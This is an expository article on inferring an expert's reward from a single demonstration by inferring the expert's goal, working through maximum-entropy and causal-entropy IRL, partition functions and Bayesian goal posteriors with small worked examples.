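# Inferring an expert's reward from one demonstration by inferring the expert's goal

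## The problem of recovering a reward from one demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An observer watches an expert act and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour a sensible choice. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts with a reward and finds good behaviour by trial and error. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, both to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

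Applications of IRL usually learn from many demonstrations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, propose a way to infer the reward from only one demonstration. They assume that the expert is trying to reach a particular state, which reduces finding the reward to finding that goal. This raises the questions of whether the reduction is valid and when the inferred goal is the expert's actual goal.

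### The vocabulary of decision processes

Suppose a town's streets form a grid of twenty corners, five from west to east and four from south to north. A river separates the two western columns of corners from the other three, and the only bridge is on the southernmost street. A woman leaves her home on the south-west corner and walks two blocks east, crossing the bridge on the second block. She then walks two blocks north and stops outside a bakery.

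The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. The *state* $s$ is the corner where she stands. At each corner she can step in one of the four directions or stay put, which gives her five *actions* $a$. A step out of town or into the river leaves her where she was. The *transition probabilities* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$. In this town nearly all of them are 0 or 1, but the bridge swings open for boats one time in ten, and then a step east leaves her on the bank. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how she got there.

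A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of each action in each state. It covers all twenty corners, including those she never visits. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the number attached to taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average,

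$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

The observer gets a *trajectory*, or *demonstration*, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T)$. In the woman's walk, $T = 4$, so the trajectory has five corners and five actions, the last of which is staying put. The observer does not see her policy or her reward.

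### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given the decision process without its reward. But more than one reward can explain the same demonstrations equally well. If the reward is zero at every corner, every policy earns zero, so the woman's walk is optimal, and so is walking in circles. The same is true if the reward is 7 at every corner. Ng and Russell noticed this at the start. Mathematicians call a problem *ill-posed* when its data do not determine a unique answer.

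Even after we throw out the silly rewards, more than one sensible reward can remain. Suppose the woman wants to be at the bakery and is also terrified of a dog that lives on the north-west corner. No shortest route to the bakery passes that corner unless it starts there, in which case the walker leaves at once. The reward "bakery" and the reward "bakery, and ten points off for the dog's corner" therefore have the same optimal policies, and an observer could not tell them apart even after following a perfectly optimal walker for years, from every corner in town.

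The dog example depends on the walker being perfect. A walker who sometimes strays would stray towards the dog less often than elsewhere, and one with a zero reward would wander at random, so imperfect experts reveal more about their rewards. But some ambiguity remains. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider three standard models of the expert, one exactly optimal and two that choose better actions with higher probability. Under each model, a set of rewards, called the *feasible set*, fits the expert's complete policy. For instance, adding 3 to the reward of every corner doesn't change how any of these experts behave.

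Fixing the scale doesn't solve the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and to add up to one, which rules out the zero reward and arbitrary rescaling. But the constant reward still meets both requirements. In the town, it would be 1/100 for each of the hundred combinations of corner and action.

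Ambiguity also affects what counts as a right answer. Comparing the inferred reward with the true one is not much use, because a rescaled reward produces identical behaviour. Arora and Doshi also point out that two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour. They prefer to measure the loss, which is how far the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward falls short of the expert when scored with the true reward. By this standard, an observer who misses the dog has made no error as long as the town doesn't change.

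### Why one demonstration is harder

So far the observer has known the expert's whole policy, as in the first two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms. A single demonstration shows much less of it. The woman's walk covers only five of the hundred state-action pairs. It shows that at home she went east when she could have gone north, which is evidence about her reward. To infer what she would have done in the eastern part of town, or on the far side of the bakery, the observer has to assume something about how she chooses.

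Kim and colleagues explain precisely why coverage matters. In their setting, each demonstrator has a known bound on how far it is from optimal and adds a constraint on the reward, so adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of feasible rewards. The set is guaranteed to shrink strictly if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its own bound, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. Their demonstrators are whole policies, which give the observer more information than a single path does. One short path, with no further demonstrations, shrinks the set only a little.

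A single path also doesn't show how likely each choice was. If the woman chooses with some randomness, one turn to the east is compatible with her turning east always or six times in ten. Luck also affects her path. If a boat had come by, the bridge would have opened and she would have spent a step standing on the riverbank. Someone who recorded only her positions might have concluded that she likes the river. Someone who also recorded her action, a step east, and knew that the bridge sometimes opens could tell that she was trying to cross. This is one reason the formal problem provides actions as well as states.

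### Why one would want the reward at all

Since the reward is so hard to determine, an obvious alternative is to copy the behaviour instead. *Behaviour cloning* does this by using supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain its main weakness, *covariate shift*. A cloned policy makes small errors, which lead it into states that the expert rarely or never visited. It has few or no examples for those states, so it makes larger errors there. A single demonstration covers so few states that the policy can reach an unfamiliar one with hardly any error. If it starts on the north-east corner of the town, it has no example to copy, whereas a machine with the reward "be at the bakery" can work out a route.

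Arora and Doshi, following Russell, note that even a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward as good as before. If the town shuts the bridge and runs a ferry from another street, the copied step east no longer leads to the bakery, but the bakery is still the goal. Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, it was hard to predict the effect of a lower one from past behaviour alone. A team of economists estimated what car owners want and computed how they would respond to untried tax rates.

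With the ferry, a wrong reward also starts to have consequences. If the ferry leaves from the north-west corner, the dog, which made no difference to any of the woman's walks, now affects whether she gets to the bakery. A machine that had inferred only the bakery as her goal would confidently walk her past the dog.

In work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, the case for inference starts from the difficulty of writing a reward down. Arora and Doshi try it for a car merging onto a motorway. A point for each action that reduces the merging car's speed relative to a car already in the lane captures one part of a safe merge, that the newcomer must slow down to match the traffic. It leaves out merging a safe distance behind that car and not too close in front of the next one, and these call for more tuning. People are much better at showing what they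 want than at specifying it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds a definition of the alignment problem on this. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the outset what that reward is, so it has to learn what the human wants in order to do well. The observer of a single demonstration has a more passive part, watching once and then acting. (The two lines of work share an abbreviation, CIRL, which Wantlin and colleagues use for their own algorithm, contrastive IRL.)

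### The goal reward

To get anywhere with one trajectory, the observer has to bring in an assumption about which rewards are possible. Wantlin and colleagues assume that the reward depends entirely on a goal $g$, which is itself a state. Their *goal reward* is

$$r_g(s_t, a_t) = (1-\gamma)\, p(s_{t+1} = g \mid s_t, a_t).$$

An action earns reward in proportion to the probability that it puts the expert at the goal on the next step. The factor $1-\gamma$ only scales the reward, so that an expert who is at the goal at every step from the first onwards collects a discounted total of 1.

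With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the bakery as $g$, the woman's first three steps earn nothing. The fourth takes her to the bakery and earns 0.1, as does each further step she stays there. If she stayed for good, her discounted total would be $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. A boat that delayed her by one step would lower it to about 0.66. The goal reward doesn't directly reward speed, but discounting makes the quickest route the best one, and once she arrives it is best to stay.

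Considering only goal rewards makes the search much smaller. There are twenty of them, one for each corner, whereas even if rewards could only be 0 or 1 at each corner, there would be $2^{20}$ reward functions, a little over a million. The twenty don't include any constant reward, such as zero, and because the scale is fixed, there are no doubled or shifted copies. In continuous settings, the list becomes a small space of vectors. For example, Wantlin and colleagues use a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, whose state has 29 numbers, but a goal in its basic task is a position on the ground, which takes only two.

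The restriction also separates what the expert wants from where the expert spends time. Wantlin and colleagues mention a person who takes a six-hour flight to attend a three-hour wedding. If we inferred the reward from the time spent, we would conclude that this person likes flying twice as much as weddings. With a goal reward for the wedding, the flight has no reward of its own but is still worth taking because it gets the person to the wedding.

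Assuming that the expert is trying to reach a single goal also rules out walking the dog and any errand with two stops. Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that not every reward function is about reaching a goal, but they point out that a goal can include more than a place. A state may also record speed, for example, so the goal can be to move in a certain way.

### The zero-shot imitation problem

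Wantlin and colleagues call their task *zero-shot imitation*. At test time the imitator receives one trajectory $\tau$ from an unknown expert policy $\pi_E$, but no reward function. It must then produce a policy that reproduces the expert's behaviour with low *regret*, meaning that the policy scores nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward. Arora and Doshi use much the same measure. The task is "zero-shot" because the imitator may not practise further in the environment or update its parameters after seeing the demonstration.

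The imitator therefore does all its learning before any demonstration arrives. It practises in a simulator, setting itself goals and learning to reach them, without human examples or rewards. This produces a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a goal as an extra input and heads for it from wherever the imitator is, and a model that infers goals from trajectories. At test time, the imitator runs the model on $\tau$ and passes the inferred goal to the policy. If that goal is "bakery", the imitator can set off for the bakery from the north-east corner without ever having seen the woman in that corner.

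The method, together with the proof behind it, relies on four assumptions about the expert and the world:

- There is a single goal. One state $g$ accounts for the whole demonstration, and the expert's reward is $r_g$ from the first step to the last.
- The expert chooses as the maximum-entropy model has it, maximising reward plus the randomness of the expert's own choices, so that better actions are likelier but not certain. A *temperature* $\alpha$ sets the weight of randomness against reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the causal version of this model the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.
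- The imitator knows the dynamics, in the sense that it has a simulator in which actions have the same consequences as they have for the expert. It need not have the transition probabilities written out.
- One *goal prior* $p(g)$, the probability of each goal before anyone has seen the demonstration, holds for the experts and for the model of them alike. This assumption belongs to the proof. In practice the imitator has no access to the distribution of goals that it will meet at test time, and chooses its own goals to train on.

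## How the maximum-entropy model gives a demonstration a probability

To compare goals, the observer has to know how probable the woman's walk would be if she wanted the bakery and if she wanted something else. A model of a perfect expert is little use for this, because it gives probability zero to any walk with a wrong turn. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed a model that gives such walks a nonzero probability, and Wantlin and colleagues build on it.

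### Imperfect drivers

Ziebart and colleagues wanted to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from 100,000 miles of GPS records. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and took its reward to be a weighted sum of the counts. Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 that, with this kind of reward, an imitator whose average counts match the expert's earns the same average reward whatever the weights are, so the imitator doesn't need to know them. But many different behaviours can match the averages. When drivers are imperfect, usually no single optimal policy matches them, but many mixtures of policies do.

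Suppose three routes lead from the station to the airport, with zero, one and two left turns respectively, and drivers average half a left turn per trip. They might split their trips evenly between the first two routes. They might also take the first route on three trips in four and the third on the rest, but the average gives no reason to conclude that nobody uses the second route.

Ziebart and colleagues chose among the candidates using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The *entropy* of a distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_\tau p(\tau) \log p(\tau)$, measures how spread out it is, and is greatest when all outcomes are equally probable. The principle is to pick the highest-entropy distribution that fits the data, since any other would add a preference that the data don't support. For the airport, this gives the three routes probabilities of 61.6,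 26.8 and 11.6 per cent. Each extra left turn multiplies the probability by about 0.43.

That constant factor follows from the mathematics. Write $f(\tau)$ for the counts of trajectory $\tau$ and $\bar f$ for the observed averages. To maximise the entropy subject to the constraints, we attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the requirement that the averages match and a multiplier $\lambda$ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one:

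$$H(p) + \theta \cdot \Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) - \bar f\Big) + \lambda \Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$. So $p(\tau)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))$. The multipliers $\theta$ are the reward weights, and $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ is the total reward of the route. At the airport, a left turn has a reward of $\log 0.43$, or about $-0.83$. Routes with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a route $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable.

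### The partition function

A single demonstration gives the observer no reliable averages to match. Wantlin and colleagues keep the exponential form and put the goal reward in place of the weighted sum. If every action has a certain outcome and the start is fixed, the probability of a demonstration under goal $g$ is

$$p(\tau \mid g) = \frac{1}{Z_g} \exp\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_g(s_t, a_t)\Big), \qquad Z_g = \sum_{\tau'} \exp\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_g(s'_t, a'_t)\Big).$$

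The second sum runs over every trajectory $\tau'$ the expert could have followed from the same start in the same number of steps. The *partition function* $Z_g$ makes the probabilities add up to one and also measures how easy it is to collect the reward under $g$.

Put the woman on the corner just south of the bakery with two steps left, and leave the boats out of it for now. Let each step that ends at the bakery pay $\log 10$, about 2.3, so that it multiplies a trajectory's weight by 10. (The goal reward paid only 0.1 per step. The temperature, explained below, accounts for the difference.) With five actions at each step, she has 25 possible trajectories:

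- Two end both steps at the bakery and weigh 100 each. She can go north and stay put, or go north and then try to walk west, where the river stops her.
- Five end one step there and weigh 10 each.
- The other eighteen never get there and weigh 1 each.

So $Z_g = 268$, and going north and then staying put has probability $100/268$, or 0.37.

If her goal were the corner where she already stands, far more of the 25 trajectories would earn reward, and $Z_g$ would be 502. Staying put twice would also have weight 100, but its probability would be only 0.20, because many other trajectories would earn reward too. If her goal were the dog's corner, which she can't reach in two steps, all 25 trajectories would have weight 1 and $Z_g$ would be 25.

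With a fixed number of steps, $Z_g$ is finite. But Ziebart and colleagues warn that for journeys of unlimited length the sum can diverge, even if every step has a negative reward. Each extra step can multiply the number of routes by up to five. If the step's negative reward only halves the weight of each route, the combined weight of the routes can grow with their length, and the long detours together outweigh the direct route.

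### Soft values

Listing trajectories soon becomes impossible. With forty steps there are $5^{40}$ of them, about $10^{28}$. A recursion called *soft value iteration* gets the same probabilities by working backwards from the last step. Write $V_t(s)$ for the value of being in state $s$ at step $t$, and $Q_t(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ there. Then

$$Q_t(s,a) = r_g(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s') \mid s,a\big], \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a),$$

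with $Q_T(s,a) = r_g(s,a)$ at the last step. The expert's policy is

$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big).$$

$V$ is the log of the sum of the exponentials of the $Q$ values, which is a softened version of the maximum that an ordinary optimiser would use. It stays close to the largest $Q$ when one action is much better than the rest, and rises above it when several are good. For forty steps in the town, the recursion needs only 4,000 values of $Q$.

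In the two-step example, with one step left, $\exp V$ is 23 at the bakery, where two of the five actions keep her in place. It is 14 on the corner to the south, and 5 on the corners to the south and east of that one. Going north first therefore has a weight of $10 \times 23 = 230$ out of 268, a probability of 0.86. Once at the bakery, she chooses to stay put with probability $10/23$, so the two actions together have probability $100/268$, as before.

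The two methods agree whenever outcomes are certain, as Gleave and Toyer prove. Each action has log-probability $r_g(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V_t(s_t)$. Adding these up along the trajectory, every value but the first cancels, which leaves

$$\log \prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_g(s_t,a_t) - V_0(s_0).$$

This is the trajectory formula with $\log Z_g = V_0(s_0)$. The partition function is the exponential of the soft value of the starting state.

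An older model made an action's probability proportional to $\exp Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*$ is the value of the action if the expert behaves perfectly afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues criticize this model using an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The older model gives each of the two roads out of A a probability of 50 per cent, so the two routes that share a road get 25 per cent each. On the return trip from B to A, the same routes have different probabilities. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions, because the soft value of the shared road is higher by $\log 2$ when two routes continue from it.

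The maximum-entropy model also did better than the older model on the taxi trips. Ziebart and colleagues trained both models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model covered 78.8 per cent of the distance actually driven, against 77.3 per cent for the older model and 72.4 per cent for a model that predicts the fastest route. The gain over the older model was small on this measure but larger in the probability given to the drivers' actual routes, which is what an observer of a single demonstration needs. That probability was nearly three times as high on average under the maximum-entropy model (a difference of 1.06 in the log).

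### Temperature

An expert with temperature $\alpha$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_g(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$ is the entropy of the choice among actions in state $s$. The policy that achieves this chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the best action takes nearly all the probability. As $\alpha$ grows, the choice approaches a roll of a five-sided die.

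Wantlin and colleagues set the temperature $\alpha = 1$ "without loss of generality". Dividing the whole objective by $\alpha$ doesn't change which policy maximises it, and gives the objective of an expert with temperature 1 and reward $r_g/\alpha$. So an expert with temperature 0.5 behaves exactly like one with temperature 1 and twice the reward.

This works only if the reward can change scale, but the goal reward has a fixed scale, with a discounted total of at most 1. If we used that reward unscaled, with $\alpha = 1$, no action could be more than $e$ times as probable as another in the same state. With five actions, even the best would have a probability of at most 0.41, and the woman would take her four steps to the bakery in that order less than 3 per cent of the time. Modelling a purposeful expert requires a lower temperature. In the example above, using a reward of $\log 10$ per step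 instead of 0.1 corresponds to $\alpha \approx 0.043$. From here on, $r_g$ stands for the reward already divided by the temperature. An observer still has to know or guess the temperature, and a wrong guess distorts the inference.

### Credit for luck

Now let the boats back in. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula that Ziebart and colleagues gave in 2008, and that Wantlin and colleagues also write, multiplies in the probability of each outcome:

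$$p(\tau \mid g) = \frac{1}{Z_g}\, \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $Z_g$ is the sum over all trajectories of the same expression without the factor $1/Z_g$. This extension attributes lucky outcomes to the expert.

A one-step example shows this. The woman stands on the riverbank beside a bridge that is open only half the time. Action $a_1$ is to stay where she is, and $a_2$ is to try to cross. Her goal is the far bank, where she gets a reward of $\log 10$. The formula gives staying a weight of 1, a successful crossing a weight of $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, and a failed attempt a weight of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The total is 6.5, so she tries to cross with probability $5.5/6.5 = 0.846$. The formula also implies that $5/5.5$, or 0.909, of her attempts succeed. But the bridge is open only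 half the time, so no policy could make her cross more often than that.

The error comes from treating the outcome as something the expert helps to choose. Gleave and Toyer rewrite the formula with the outcome probabilities inside the exponential, where each becomes a penalty of $-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The modelled expert can choose any outcome if she accepts its penalty. An open bridge carries a penalty of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and earns her a reward of 2.3.

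Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation. They imagined drawing the outcome of every action in every state at random in advance. The world is then deterministic, so the earlier model applies, and its results can be averaged over all possible draws. This average is generally intractable, so they assumed that $Z_g$ is the same for every draw. That assumption fails at the bridge, where $Z_g$ is 11 when the bridge is open and 2 when it is closed. Even the exact average would be wrong there. It would have 65 per cent of attempts succeeding, because it describes a woman who knows whether the bridge is open before she decides.

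Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call that derivation heuristic and supply a rigorous one. They look for the distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's average counts while staying as close as possible to the world's dynamics. They measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. The solution is exactly the 2008 formula. This justifies the formula as a distribution, but not as a model of someone acting under uncertainty, because the distribution only has to be close to the dynamics and can depart from them wherever that helps to match the counts.

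With the goal reward, the formula does not favour lucky outcomes over a single step, because $r_g(s,a)$ already averages over the next state. Trying to cross earns the woman $0.5 \log 10$ whether or not she gets over. Over two steps, the formula does favour lucky outcomes. Suppose that once across she stays across and earns $\log 10$ for the second step, while after a failed attempt she can wait or try again. The formula then gives her first attempt a 71 per cent chance of success.

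### The causal version

Two years later, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by maximising the *causal entropy*, which adds up the entropy of each action given only what the expert has seen so far. The dynamics are fixed, so the maximisation can change only the policy. The solution is the soft value recursion above, with its ordinary average $\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')]$ over outcomes. The trajectory formula in effect uses $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp V_{t+1}(s')]$ instead, which is larger whenever the outcomes differ in value, because the exponential gives extra weight to the high-value ones.

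At the bridge, half of the woman's attempts to cross succeed. If she again receives the reward on arrival, trying to cross is now worth $0.5 \log 10 \approx 1.15$ and staying is worth 0, so she tries with probability $3.16/4.16 = 0.760$.

| | Stays | Tries and arrives | Tries and fails | Success rate of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory formula | 0.154 | 0.769 | 0.077 | 0.909 |
| Causal version | 0.240 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.500 |

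The gap can be far wider, as in an example that Gleave and Toyer give, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A safe path leads to a reward of 1, while a shortcut leads to the same reward half the time and to a reward of $-100$ otherwise. Without discounting, the trajectory formula gives the shortcut a probability of one third, nearly all of it on the lucky outcome. The causal version gives the shortcut a probability of about $10^{-22}$, so an observer who used the trajectory formula would greatly overestimate how often a sensible person takes the risk.

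Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the causal version has the smallest worst-case error among all ways of predicting the expert's actions from what has happened so far. The error is measured by the log of the probability given to the actual actions, and the worst case is taken over all experts with the same average counts. The older approach has no such guarantee. They compared the two in a simulated pursuit game with three players on a four-by-four grid, where a player's attempt to move could fail up to 80 per cent of the time. They fitted both models on five runs of forty steps and predicted the actions in another run. The causal version consistently predicted better across six versions of the game. The test was small, but its design didn't favour the causal model, since the players followed optimal plans with a randomly varying horizon rather than the soft policy.

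### The likelihood of a goal

Under the causal version, a demonstration's probability splits into factors that belong to the world and factors that belong to the expert:

$$p(\tau \mid g) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \prod_{t} \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The bridge opens for boats equally often whatever the woman wants, so the starting and transition probabilities are the same for every goal. When the observer compares two goals, they cancel:

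$$\frac{p(\tau \mid g)}{p(\tau \mid g')} = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{g'}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The likelihood of a goal is proportional to the product of the probabilities of the observed actions given that goal. The dynamics still matter because they determine which actions are sensible for each goal, but the chance outcome of an action is no evidence about the expert's goal.

Suppose the observer at the unreliable bridge sees the woman try to cross and fail. Her goal could be the far bank or the near bank, and the near-bank goal gives a reward of $\log 10$ if she ends the step there. An expert who wanted the near bank would try to cross with probability 0.240, so the attempt favours the far bank by about 3.2 to 1, whether or not it succeeds. The trajectory formula favours the far bank by 24 to 1 if she gets across, but the near bank by 4 to 1 if she fails. The observer who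 saw only her positions made the same mistake in concluding that she liked the river.

The difference between the two versions can also be written as a correction for luck. With uncertain outcomes, the values no longer cancel completely along the trajectory, and the log of the product becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_g(s_t,a_t) - V_0(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big( V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s') \mid s_t,a_t\big] \Big).$$

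Each term in the last sum is how much better off a step left the expert than she could have expected. Gleave and Toyer drop these terms when they average over the expert's distribution of demonstrations, because good and bad luck cancel out. They consider dropping the terms a reasonable approximation for large datasets. With one demonstration there is nothing to average over, so the terms have to be kept.

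Discounting is another reason to work with the product of action probabilities, because the ratio of action probabilities between two goals is valid with or without a discount. Multiplying the next state's value by $\gamma$ in the recursion still gives a proper policy, but the product of its probabilities no longer equals the exponential of the discounted reward divided by a constant. Gleave and Toyer recover that form by raising the probability of the action at step $t$ to the power $\gamma^t$, but the result is not a normalised probability distribution.

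An observer with a simulator can sample trajectories from the causal version by running the policy $\pi_g$ and recording what happens, without calculating the partition function. At each step, the policy selects an action and the simulator generates the outcome without using the goal. Each trajectory therefore occurs with exactly the probability that the causal version gives it.

Wantlin and colleagues generate their training trajectories this way. They claim that a fully trained policy produces trajectories distributed according to the trajectory formula, which is true in general only when outcomes are certain. But they aim to train the policy that maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its own choices, which is the causal expert. If their imitator were trained at the unreliable bridge, half its attempts to cross would fail, and a model that learned from those attempts would learn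 that an expert who wants to cross often ends up on the near bank.

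## From the probability of a demonstration to a belief about the goal

The maximum-entropy model starts from a goal and gives the probability of each walk. An observer who has watched one walk needs the reverse, the probability of each goal. Bayes' rule makes the conversion:

$$p(g \mid \tau) = \frac{p(\tau \mid g)\, p(g)}{p(\tau)}.$$

The left-hand side is the *goal posterior*, the probability of goal $g$ after seeing the demonstration, and $p(g)$ is the goal prior. The denominator $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the demonstration averaged over all goals. It is the same whichever goal the observer is considering, so its only job is to make the posterior add up to one. If actions have certain outcomes, putting in the formula for $p(\tau \mid g)$ gives the posterior that Wantlin and colleagues use:

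$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\, \exp\Big(\sum_{t} r_g(s_t, a_t) - \log Z_g\Big).$$

A goal is therefore more probable if it is common and if the demonstration collects more reward under it, but less probable if that reward is easy to collect, because then $Z_g$ is large.

Wantlin and colleagues use the same expression when outcomes are uncertain, which brings back the credit for luck. The causal version avoids this. Its posterior is

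$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g) \prod_t \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and it agrees with the first formula when outcomes are certain. An observer can compute it while the expert is still moving. After each action, the observer multiplies the current probability of every goal by the probability of that action under the goal, then rescales. The partition function doesn't appear, but its work is still done, because the probabilities of the actions in each state already add up to one.

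### Two steps in the town

The example of the woman on the corner south of the bakery, with two steps left, shows how much the normalisation matters. Suppose she goes north and then stays put, and all twenty corners have the same prior probability of being her goal. As before, there are no boats, and each step that ends at the goal multiplies a trajectory's weight by 10.

An observer who looked only at the reward would give the bakery a weight of 100 and every other corner a weight of 1, making the bakery 84 per cent probable. Dividing each weight by its own $Z_g$ lowers this to 39 per cent. The bakery is still by far the most probable corner, but the eleven corners that she can't reach in two steps now have 46 per cent between them.

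This is because all 25 trajectories are equally likely if her goal is out of reach, so the one the observer saw has probability 1/25. That is low, but if she had wanted to stay on the corner where she started, the probability that she would walk north and stay there would be only 1/502. The unreachable goals together represent the possibility that she is wandering at random, which the observer can't rule out after two steps.

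The 46 per cent also depends on cutting off her plan after two steps. If her goal is the north-east corner, the model has her wander at random because she can't arrive in time, though in reality she would still walk towards it. With a longer horizon, or an unlimited one with discounting, the model predicts first steps towards distant goals, so her first steps can be evidence for or against those goals.

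### Where the idea comes from

Goal inference of this kind is older than contrastive IRL. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used it to explain how people understand each other. They showed people a figure moving around an animated world with several marked goals, and asked which goal it was heading for. In their model, which they called *inverse planning*, the viewer assumes that the figure plans its route and usually, but not always, picks good actions. The viewer then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the route to the goal.

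In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa reversed the roles, with a person inferring a robot's goal. They wanted the robot to move so that the person could quickly tell which object it was reaching for. To plan such a motion, the robot needs a model of the person's inference. Their model scores each target by the extra cost of the robot's detour if it is heading there. This is the cost of the motion so far plus the lowest cost of finishing at the target, minus the lowest cost of reaching the target from the start. The score falls exponentially as this extra cost grows.

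Suppose a robot arm could have reached a cup from its starting position with 3 units of effort, or a bottle with 10. It has now spent 4 units, and from its current position it needs 2 more to reach the cup or 7 more to reach the bottle. The total is 6 for the cup and 11 for the bottle, so the motion is a detour of 3 units for the cup but only 1 for the bottle. It therefore favours the bottle by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, although the cup would look more likely from the totals alone. Subtracting the effort needed from the start serves the same purpose as dividing by the partition function.

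In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020), Eysenbach and colleagues applied the posterior to machines that learn several tasks at once. A failed attempt at one task may be a good example of another, so the machine can reuse old attempts by inferring which task each one suits. Choosing the task with the highest reward would assign too many attempts to tasks where reward is plentiful. Subtracting each task's $\log Z$ from its reward makes the tasks comparable. Wantlin and colleagues take their interpretation of the partition function from this paper.

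### The flight and the wedding

A small example makes the informal remark about the six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding exact. Each step lasts three hours. The traveller starts at home, and at each step at home he can stay or board a flight. The flight takes two steps, during which he has no choices to make, and he spends the next step at the wedding. If H, F and W stand for a step at home, in flight and at the wedding, the four possible three-step paths are HHH, HHF, HFF and FFW.

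His goal may be any of the three states. The table gives each path's weight under each goal, again with a factor of 10 for every step at the goal.

| Path | Goal: home | Goal: flight | Goal: wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| HHF | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| HFF | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| FFW | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Total ($Z_g$) | 1111 | 211 | 13 |

The observer starts with equal priors and sees FFW. If the observer uses only the reward, the weights are 1, 100 and 10, which give the flight a probability of 0.90 and the wedding 0.09. This makes the mistake of inferring the reward from the time spent. Dividing each weight by its $Z_g$ gives $1/1111$, $100/211$ and $10/13$. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the flight a probability of 0.38 and the wedding 0.62.

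The traveller's only decision on this path is to board at the first opportunity. Someone who wants to attend the wedding does this with probability $10/13$, or 0.77, because any delay means missing it. Someone who loves flying does it with probability $100/211$, or 0.47, because he can just as well spend a step at home first and still have two steps in the air. The time on the plane is no evidence for either goal, because everyone who boards has to sit through it.

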